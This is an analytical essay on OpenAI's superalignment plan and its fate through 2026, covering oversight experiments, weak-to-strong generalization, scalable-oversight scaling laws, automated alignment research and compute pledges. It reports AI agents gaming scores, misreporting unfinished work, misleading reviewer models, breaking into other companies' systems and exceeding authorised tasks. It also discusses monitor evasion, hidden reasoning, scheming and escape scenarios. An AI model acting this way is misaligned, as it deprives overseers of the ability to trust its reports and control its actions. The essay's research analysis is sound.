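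Experiments with people outside their own field have been discouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after questioning an AI model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting its answers. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave them no clear advantage overall.

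In a second study, participants searched the internet to check an AI's answers and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. They concluded that part of the reason was probably that people knew things the model did not. That advantage shrinks as models learn more, and it might be very small against a superintelligence.

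Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that combining human and AI answers improved accuracy little, even with GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, while the majority answer of people recruited online was correct on 49.9%. Choosing between the two answers by how confident each side was raised accuracy only to 69.3%. The human answer was right and the model's wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect way of choosing would have reached only about 78%.

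The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions where the model's confidence was lowest. Accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because people adopted correct suggestions. People were not significantly better at overruling the model when its suggestions were wrong. Splitting questions into smaller parts raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, but it did not help people spot deception, which is a serious weakness in a method for supervising a system that might deceive them. Xu and colleagues suspect that the parts covered what a conversation was about and left out whether somebody in it was lying.

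Specialists should do better than members of the public, but they also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

Hearing two AIs argue opposite sides may help a judge more than consulting one AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites several experiments in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after consulting a single AI. However, the experimenters made the single AI defend the wrong answer half the time. A debate should beat an adviser that unreliable, so these results do not show that it would beat simply trusting a model that is usually right.

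Another weakness of using AI to review AI is that one model can mislead another. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research essay based mainly on its author's own work with Claude, reports that AI reviewers gave a reasonable picture of simple projects. On harder projects, misleading write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewers that another AI had achieved something it had not. This occasionally happened even when the author had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved.

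AI help is therefore most useful when the person can confirm each point and the assistant does not make the same mistakes as the system it is reviewing. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using the formal versions of these methods in production.

### When good behaviour carries over to unsupervised tasks

People may not need to judge everything a model does, because a model that learns to be honest on tasks they can check may also be honest on tasks they cannot. OpenAI's conclusion follows from the fourth premise only if honesty does not reliably carry over in this way.

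There is some evidence that it happens. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reported that Anthropic's models had become much better aligned over six months in 2025, according to tests in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving. Fairly simple changes to training had reduced some kinds of harmful behaviour by agents to almost nothing. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also reports that more capable models have so far been better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. This is real progress, and it would have surprised anyone who took OpenAI's argument to mean that alignment would steadily worsen as models improved.

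However, good test results do not always carry over to real use, as Claude's break-ins during security exercises later in 2026 showed. Leike also acknowledged that his team had worked for much of 2025 on what he called "hard fuzzy tasks" but had made little progress. These are difficult tasks, such as alignment research itself, with no clear way to tell a good result from a bad one.

Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much the kind of task matters. Leike described it as better aligned than the earlier Anthropic models he mentioned. Redwood Research's author found that it regularly left large, loosely specified projects unfinished and then claimed to have completed them. Both accounts may be accurate, because Anthropic tests for misbehaviour that another AI can recognise, while the Redwood author gave the model unusually difficult work that was hard to check. He suspects that training on such work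 had rewarded the model for looking successful, much as judges in the RLHF example reward a convincing wrong answer. He put the chance of this behaviour being greatly reduced within a year at about 70%, but expected similar problems to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what a good result is.

Researchers have also seen early signs of the second problem in footnote B, that models might detect supervision. Leike reported that some training data had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise when it was in a test. After Anthropic removed the data, the model recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less, so its good behaviour had not depended on recognising tests. That is reassuring about Opus 4.5, but a superintelligence would probably be much better at telling a test from real use.

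OpenAI's statement that current techniques "will not scale" was too confident, because they might scale if good behaviour carried over far enough, and nobody has shown that it cannot. Its statement that it had no solution was much better supported, because by the standard in footnote C a solution needs convincing evidence as well as a method. In January 2026 Leike still called the problem unsolved, though he thought it increasingly looked solvable. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which its author first wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, takes a similar position but describes most current models as "pretty well aligned".

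That evidence is hard to get, because testing whether a model behaves well on tasks that people cannot judge requires someone to judge the results. Researchers can partly get round this by giving people questions outside their field and comparing their judgements with specialists' answers. But no specialist knows the answers to questions that only a superintelligence could solve.

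## The plan to automate alignment research and the tests of it

OpenAI's plan in 2023 was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that could work out how to align a superintelligence, since nobody at the company knew how. The company would train it, check that it was trustworthy and run it on vast amounts of computing power. Its research would help align a somewhat more capable successor, which would help align the next one, and so on up to superintelligence. Leike told Filan that the plan was somewhat crazy, because it would "use AI to solve the problem that we are creating by building AI", but he thought it was the best one available.

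### Automating research task by task

Leike expected AI to take over one type of task at a time, rather than replace one employee at a time. Some alignment work is ordinary machine learning, such as coding and running experiments. Leike thought the rest of the industry would automate that work anyway. His team would concentrate on work specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiment might improve human oversight.

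Leike wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the alignment research, because the work left for people limits how much gets done. This would let the team do 100 or 1,000 times as much. He thought the team was unlikely to have more than a hundred people and expected nearly all its growth to come from copies of the AI, which is why the plan needed so much computing power.

The four years were to end in mid-2027. Leike wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align the automated researcher, and to have mostly finished building the researcher by mid-2026. That would leave a year for it to work on aligning superintelligence. His team had already tried GPT-4 on research tasks and found that it wasn't smart enough to help much. If later models also fell short, he said, the project would take longer, but the problem would be less urgent.

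Leike gave an 85% chance that some version of the plan would align superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market at only 15%, but that was for success within four years, a much harder target. Leike later warned against reading too much into his optimism, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as saying, "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn’t mean it’s solved."

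### Why the first researcher might be easier to align

Leike described the automated researcher as a "minimal viable product" for alignment, meaning the simplest version that is good enough to use. It would be only about as smart as the people checking it, so they could still follow much of its work. It would also have to behave well on only one kind of work, rather than on everything, as a superintelligence would.

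An automated alignment researcher wouldn't need goals that last for years, which are the most worrying kind in the argument about power-seeking. People could give it small tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, and then combine the results. Because it would be used in-house, it also wouldn't have to compete with other companies' products, whereas a company may lose customers if it makes its chatbot safer but less capable. The automated researcher would only have to be more useful than hiring more people, so its developers could accept safer training methods that make it less capable.

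Filan objected that a system able to solve alignment would have to be creative, good at planning and very knowledgeable about how AI goes wrong, which already sounded dangerous. Leike replied that nobody knew in which order AI would acquire these abilities. He proposed measuring each model's skill at research separately from its skill at dangerous things, such as deceiving people or copying itself off the company's computers. Ideally, models would become useful for research well before they became dangerous.

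OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an AI "research intern". In July, it had discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and in August it had found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. A company can still use such models under strict security, but it can't rely on them being too weak to do harm.

### Training, validation and stress tests

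OpenAI divided the work into training the researcher, validating it and stress-testing the whole process.

To train the researcher, developers need a way to reward good work on tasks that people cannot judge well. One approach is scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge the work. In a version called recursive reward modelling, people train an assistant to help them judge fairly easy work. With its help they can judge harder work and train a better assistant, which helps them judge even harder work. Another approach is to train the model on tasks people can judge and study how well its behaviour generalizes to tasks they can't. Leike suggested training one researcher with each approach and having the two check each other's answers.

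Validation is meant to distinguish an automated researcher that is trying to help from one that is only pretending. Leike wanted to keep the validation tests out of training, because passing a test is much weaker evidence once a model has been trained to pass it. One kind of validation is an automated search for situations in which the model misbehaves. Another is automated interpretability, which uses AI to explain what happens inside a model. OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron, or unit, in the much smaller GPT-2. Leike said the explanations generally weren't very good, partly because most neurons don't do anything a person would easily recognise. But a language model could score the explanations, so researchers could tell whether a new method improved them.

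To stress-test their methods, researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether the methods caught them. The models' secret goals would be harmless, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase. These tests are good at exposing useless detectors, since nobody should rely on one that misses a model trained to deceive. Passing them is weaker evidence that a detector works, because a model that learned to deceive on its own might do it differently.

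### The weak-to-strong experiment

In December 2023 the team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a large experiment that used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the superintelligence. For each pair of models, the team took three steps.

1. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task. Its score is the weak performance.
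2. The small model labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and they trained the large model on those labels. Its score is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the strong ceiling, which stands for the best the large model can do.

They then calculated how much of the difference between the two models the weak supervision had recovered:

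Performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the three scores are 60, 75 and 90, the result is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 50%. A result of 0% means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. A high percentage doesn't mean the model is reliable. In this example, the model gets a quarter of the questions wrong, and it would get a tenth wrong even with a result of 100%.

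A student model can outperform its teacher because it already has many abilities from pre-training, and the labels mainly specify which task to do. Suppose a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative but gets the sarcastic ones wrong. A larger model that can detect sarcasm may learn from these labels to recognise positive reviews, and label the sarcastic ones correctly. But if training continues for long enough, it may also learn to copy the small model's mistakes.

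All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in pre-training as the smallest. The tasks were chess puzzles, reward modelling, and 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense. In reward modelling, which is part of RLHF, the model had to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer.

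| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the models were closer in size | Using models of intermediate size |
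| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training without labels, though most of the gap remained |

The confidence method gave the most striking result. Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it disagrees with its teacher. Burns and colleagues added a reward for confidence in the student's own answer, even when the teacher disagreed. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method works when the student's own answers are usually right, as they were on these questions. If a student were confident in a wrong interpretation of what people wanted, the method could reinforce that error.

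The chess experiment tried a small-scale version of OpenAI's plan to align each generation of AI with help from the one before. The smallest model taught a somewhat larger one, which taught a larger one still, which taught the largest. This worked much better than having the smallest model teach the largest directly. However, in early trials the same method helped only slightly with language questions and not at all with reward modelling.

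The experiment showed that a model doesn't have to inherit all its supervisor's mistakes, which is encouraging for the plan. But the results were worst on reward modelling, the task closest to real alignment training. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work, which OpenAI had also argued in July.

### How the setup differs from people supervising a superintelligence

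Burns and colleagues pointed out two ways in which their large models may have had an easier task than a superintelligence would. One is that the large models were surprisingly bad at copying the small models' mistakes, and the larger they were, the fewer they copied. A superintelligence trained on human writing would probably know very well what mistakes people make, so it might learn to give the answer a person would approve of, even when it knew a better one.

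The other is that the models' pre-training text included many correct human answers to similar questions, so weak supervision may only have had to bring out knowledge the models already had. Pre-training text doesn't contain a superhuman answer to the alignment problem, because nobody has written one.

The researchers also knew the correct answers, so they could calculate the gap recovered and see which methods worked. To reduce the risk of fooling themselves, they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while they developed their methods. People supervising a superintelligence would have no correct answers to compare with, which could matter a lot. On language questions, the researchers recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap when they used the correct answers to choose when to stop training than when they let training finish.

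The experiment also didn't test deception. The large models had no reason to hide what they knew, so the main danger was that they would copy their supervisors' mistakes. A method that prevents copying might not stop a model that understands what its supervisor wants and pretends to provide it.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, supports some of this caution. It found that the main limits come from the weak supervisor and from what training rewards. The supervisor has to be fairly accurate and well calibrated, so that when it is 70% sure, for example, it is right about 70% of the time. People are often badly calibrated, including the programmers who missed planted mistakes.

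### Oversight as the gap grows

The plan also depends on scalable oversight, which can succeed only if AI-assisted judging keeps working as the overseen system gets smarter. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which weaker language models could judge stronger ones under some conditions, but not when the gap between them was too large. It also cites evidence that feedback on each step of a mathematical argument trains a model better than feedback on the final answer alone.

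Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight depends on the gap. They had language models play four games in which one side acted as overseer and the other tried to defeat it. Each model received one rating as an overseer, O, and another as an opponent, S, much like chess ratings:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

An overseer rated equal to its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, to find out whether being smarter helped the overseer or its opponent more. The last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen system is 400 points ahead in general ability.

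| Game | Overseer's job | Side that gains more from general ability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hostile player in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a harmful flaw in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate did best by far, but a judge who guessed between the two sides would be right half the time. The rates fell further for systems more than 400 points ahead.

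These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee the next. Smaller steps make each stage safer, but every stage has to succeed. Suppose an overseer succeeds 95% of the time against an equally capable system, both sides gain equally from general ability, and the final system is 400 points ahead.

| Stages | Gap at each stage | Chance that each stage succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
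|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 200 points | 86% | 73% |
| 4 | 100 points | 91% | 70% |
| 8 | 50 points | 93% | 58% |

Reaching superintelligence in two stages is safer than in one, but eight stages are less safe than either. Many small steps therefore don't make the process safe unless each one is extremely reliable. For comparison, Engels and colleagues mention that American nuclear reactors must keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year.

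The percentages from the four games are not forecasts, because the models are now old and pretending to escape in a story is very different from escaping. The flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people, and smarter models were better at writing flawed programs that still ran but not at hiding the flaws. The debate results also rest on the assumption that the two debaters wouldn't cooperate to fool the judge. The more lasting result is that the balance differs so much between games, which suggests developers should look for forms of oversight, like debate, in which the overseer gains more from being smarter.

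### AI systems doing alignment research in 2026

By 2026, researchers could test the plan's central idea directly by giving alignment problems to AI agents. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The agents had to train a small model using labels from a model about an eighth of its size. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings in a forum. Two of the paper's five authors, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had also worked on the 2023 experiment.

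Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, after about 800 hours of combined work that cost $18,000. They made much less progress when the researchers didn't give them different starting points, because they all soon settled on similar ideas.

The agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming. Their second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made programming worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given. Some agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving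 the problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covered ten problems instead of one, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train these faults out of small models. They closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. Their best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

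The agents did better than people, though the comparison was not quite fair. The researchers gave 28 people with experience in AI safety up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people worked on. But each person submitted an idea without being able to test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of that many noisy scores is usually partly luck.

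In one part of the August work, a weaker model helped to align a stronger one, an approach close to OpenAI's 2023 plan. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's method used just over 2,000 training examples, far fewer than Anthropic's own procedure.

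This is impressive evidence that AI can do useful alignment work, but it doesn't solve the problem of supervision. Existing tests determined which methods worked, so Sonnet 5 didn't have to judge the stronger model's behaviour itself. A more cautiously titled version of the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

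The agents sometimes tried to cheat. A monitoring model found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 records of their work, or 2.4%. At that rate, a company running 10,000 sessions a day would have to catch about 240 sessions with attempts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal it in its written reasoning, but future models might not.

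Researchers disagree about how much these agents still need people. Chen and colleagues found that starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to the results. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas, and that agents are not good enough at finding cheating in research. The findings probably differ because the tasks did. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a score to improve, whereas *Aligning Autoresearch* was about creating tests, which requires deciding what is worth measuring. Anthropic likewise expects the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from coming up with ideas to evaluating them.

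### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune, that system would be able to set its own research questions.

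An intern in this sense still needs a lot of supervision. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning. This is far from the 99% automation Leike had in mind, although people didn't necessarily do half the work, since some interventions may have taken only a minute.

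The new target is later and less specific than Leike's. In 2023 he hoped to have an automated alignment researcher mostly finished by mid-2026. The system OpenAI plans for 2028 is a general AI researcher, which the company says "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". It probably will be able to do alignment research, but whether it does will depend on what the company uses it for. OpenAI also wrote that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities.

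### Whether people could trust the first researcher

People can safely rely on an automated researcher only if they have already aligned it well enough, so the plan seems to require part of the solution it is meant to produce. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith argues that this is not a vicious circle, because building a trustworthy researcher of human ability should be no harder than building a trustworthy superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence without help, they could also build the researcher, which could then help with the rest. People might also be able to build only the researcher on their own, in which case automation would be their only way to reach a trustworthy superintelligence.

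This is a good argument for preferring the plan to having people do all the research themselves, but it doesn't establish that either would work. Carlsmith accepts that both might fail, and says that people might then have to avoid building superintelligence or find ways to enhance human researchers first.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a capable AI researcher could fail. It might be scheming, which means deceiving people to gain power, and sabotage its research or hold back its best work. Or it might have no such plan and still produce bad research because people reward work that looks good. Leike's answer to scheming was the validation and stress tests, and for bad research he argued that judging research is easier than doing it.

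How well people can judge the work depends on what kind it is. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds:

- Some research aims to improve a number, such as the score on a test for deception. This is the easiest kind to judge.
- Much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science. People have to interpret the results, but they can test an interpretation with further experiments. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating this kind, because people have a good record of judging science.
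- Conceptual research includes developing theories of how AI might go wrong and overall arguments that a system is safe. Often nobody can test these when they are needed, so people can only think and argue about them, as philosophers do, and they may never agree.

Carlsmith proposes automating experimental work first and using it to improve methods for judging conceptual work. For example, thousands of automated researchers could test different forms of debate, or study the insides of models much more thoroughly than people can. He thinks experimental work may be nearly enough to build the first trustworthy automated researcher, though he isn't sure. The 2026 results fit the first step of this proposal, since agents did very well when they had a score to improve. They provide little evidence about conceptual research, which the agents did not attempt.

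*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic, even about AI systems that are not scheming. It argues that they are likely to produce research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors, and that these would be harder to find than the errors in human research. Difficult tasks include working out what a good test result implies about whether a model is aligned, and combining many related pieces of evidence into one judgement about safety.

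Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. The chance that all three miss it is only 0.1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they all fail on the same models. An automated researcher that wrongly treated the tests as independent would report a risk 100 times too low, even if every experiment in its report was correct.

This is a serious problem for Carlsmith's proposal, because experimental research also requires such judgements. Leike's reply is weakest here too. He admitted to Filan that experts don't agree on what good alignment research is, and he later reported little progress on training models to do tasks without a clear measure of success. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on questions that only specialists can judge, or on research problems that people solved after the model's training cutoff. Researchers could then check results against known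 answers, but they wouldn't learn much about problems that no person has solved.

### Whether the plan would speed up capabilities

An AI that can do alignment research can probably also do research that makes AI more capable. Leike raised this problem himself when he spoke to Filan, saying that such a system might soon help to train a much more capable successor. He expected this to be harder in practice than it sounds, because training a large new model takes months, and people could keep using the existing system for alignment research in the meantime. Filan later asked whether a vastly larger alignment workforce would feed into recursive self-improvement. Leike said it had to, because AI could not keep improving itself unless alignment also improved greatly. He thought very fast progress was reasonably likely, and that human researchers could not keep up with it without automated ones.

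Leike also argued that alignment would gain more from automation because fewer people work on it. Whether this is right depends on how the gains are shared. Suppose 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities. If AI adds the equivalent of 1,000 researchers to each field, alignment research grows elevenfold while capabilities research only doubles. But if AI makes everyone ten times as productive, capabilities research stays ten times as large as alignment research. Companies determine the outcome by how they divide their chips between the two fields.

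Carlsmith concludes instead from the same danger that refusing to automate alignment research could make things worse. If AI greatly speeds up capabilities research while safety work still depends on a small number of slow human researchers, safety will almost certainly fall behind. He also warns that a trustworthy automated researcher could arrive too late, or get too little computing power and money to finish the work. He has no clever answer to this, and says people would need to limit the growth of capabilities to give alignment research enough time.

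OpenAI's figures suggest that restricting one model would not be enough to let automated alignment research catch up. In August 2026 the company tightened security around Astra, and the computing power it used for training and experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in the following week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. A company that wanted alignment research to catch up would have to reserve chips for it, because otherwise its researchers would probably use them for other work.

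## The fate of the team and OpenAI's position in 2026

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It hoped to solve the core technical problems in the same period, which ran until mid-2027. But it disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received anything close to the promised amount.

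### What 20% meant

OpenAI's pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the compute the company had secured "to date" in July 2023, which is much less than a fifth of what it would have by 2027. Genewein and colleagues' estimates for spending and chip performance imply that the computing power available for AI grows about 3.75-fold a year. If OpenAI's compute grew at that rate, 20% of the 2023 amount would equal about 5% of its total after one year and 0.4% after three.

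The pledge was also ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said the team never got a clear explanation of how OpenAI would calculate the 20%, and mentioned several possible readings. This table compares three, assuming the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computation a year.

| Reading of the pledge | Units in the first year | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 80 |
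| 5% every year | 5 | 20 |
| 2% for three years, then the rest | 2 | 20 |

Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for three years and still claimed to be keeping its promise, and nobody could have disproved it until 2027. Outsiders could have checked the pledge much more easily if it had specified an amount of chip time for each quarter.

### How the team lost its compute and its leaders

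OpenAI set its teams' compute budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for more between allocations. Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests. The team, which had about 25 members at the end, published its weak-to-strong experiment in December 2023, but one source said that the compute shortage limited its work on more ambitious ideas.

Five of the sources said the compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. The team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, OpenAI was failing to keep its promise even while Sutskever, one of its founders, was leading the team.

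Sutskever formally left in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. It told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research.

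Kahn's report is probably right that the team got far less compute than it expected. His sources were anonymous, so readers cannot judge their motives, but they agreed that there was a shortage, though not on when it began, and Leike complained about compute under his own name. OpenAI could have answered them by saying how much compute the team had received, but it did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. OpenAI's promise was worded too vaguely to easily tell how far short of it the company fell.

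Safety researchers who are spread across a company and work alongside the people training a model may find problems sooner and have a better chance of getting them fixed. But the Superalignment team was working on a problem that the company's products did not have yet. A researcher on a product team will usually have to deal with current faults first, and there may be nobody on that team responsible for asking whether the methods used to fix them would work on a superintelligence.

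OpenAI also broadened the pledge. In August 2024, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. Safety efforts can include stopping ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice, so OpenAI could meet this version without doing any research on superintelligence. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring added about 20% to the company's computing costs. This substantial expense is for monitoring models OpenAI already has, whereas the 2023 pledge was for research on models that did not exist.

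### From advance preparation to learning from each model

Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that OpenAI needed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. In the excerpt quoted in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, they wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that empirical understanding could help. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI had deliberately aimed at systems far beyond AGI.

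OpenAI later explained its reasons in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It argued that if AGI were going to arrive in a sudden jump, developers could only practise for it, by treating existing systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI had done this in 2019, when it initially withheld GPT-2, a language model that is very weak by present standards. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

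Learning from real use works well when mistakes are small and people can correct them before the next model arrives. Some of the worst faults in AI systems have appeared only in unusual, unplanned situations, which is a good reason to study systems in real use. However, people would have no warning of a fault that appears only when a system is powerful enough to resist correction. If AI systems improve their successors quickly, people may also have very little time to learn from each one. OpenAI's approach therefore depends on each model being only a small step beyond the last, which the company cannot fully control while it has competitors.

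### What OpenAI kept and what it added

OpenAI's position in late 2026 appears in three texts. Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* on 6 September and *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November.

| | July 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State of alignment | No solution for superintelligence | No company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer |
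| Target date for solving it | Mid-2027 | None in *An Alien Mind* |
| Automated research | An automated alignment researcher | A general AI researcher that also works on alignment |
| If safety falls behind | OpenAI's findings may help people "plan appropriately" | OpenAI will withhold further scaling as needed |
| Limits on ability | None in the announcement | Shared limits on how far AI exceeds people |
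| Is alignment enough? | Not discussed | Perhaps not, even if it is perfect |

OpenAI's central admission of 2023 therefore still holds after three years of research. The new version is in one way more worrying, because Pachocki is describing a reason to slow down now, whereas OpenAI was then describing a problem with future systems. He does so even though the company's GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than its predecessor.

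Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, trying to achieve the goal people set, from value alignment, acting on good principles even when instructions are unclear or the situation is new. OpenAI's 2023 phrase "follow human intent" is closer to goal alignment, but Pachocki thinks value alignment matters more in the long run. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the difference. OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but still broke into another company's systems. They had learned a particular rule without reliably learning the principle behind it, which was to stay out of places where they didn't belong.

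Pachocki says both main methods for teaching a model values have weaknesses. Developers can reward the model for following a written set of principles, but this works best in situations that resemble its training. They can also build on the good behaviour described in the text the model learns from, but later training on very hard tasks may teach it to reinterpret its principles whenever they get in the way.

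OpenAI has relied heavily on reading what its models write while they reason. A reasoning model works through a problem in words before it answers, and another AI can check those words for signs of a bad plan. OpenAI tries to reward only the result, not the reasoning, so that models don't learn to hide such plans. If a teacher punished students for mentioning cheating in their rough notes, some would keep cheating and stop writing about it.

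This method is becoming less reliable. Pachocki explains that an agent's reasoning now mixes with its messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and newer ones can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Pachocki hopes that monitors with direct access to a model's internal workings will help, but he expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

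Pachocki also goes further than OpenAI did in 2023 about what AI systems might do. OpenAI's original announcement mentioned only disempowerment and extinction as possible outcomes and did not predict that a system would seek either, although Kahn described it as a warning about systems "seeking to kill or enslave people". Pachocki now expects some agents to pursue their own objectives and to bargain with, trick or blackmail people to get help. This could begin when someone trains an agent to do harm and it does far more harm than they wanted.

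Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep building smarter models quickly is to defend people against other AI. For example, a company with a very capable model can find security holes in a hospital's computer system before an attacker does. This is a serious argument, but if it were the only consideration, no one could ever stop, because there will always be another model to defend against. Pachocki partly accepts this and writes that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

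### Pauses, a shelved model and new procedures

Within two weeks of publishing *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI had to act on its promise to hold back scaling. On 20 September it stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

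OpenAI had already slowed some work in August. It gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*: the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking under OpenAI's safety rules. The company also began to rewrite those rules.

On 28 September, during the second pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

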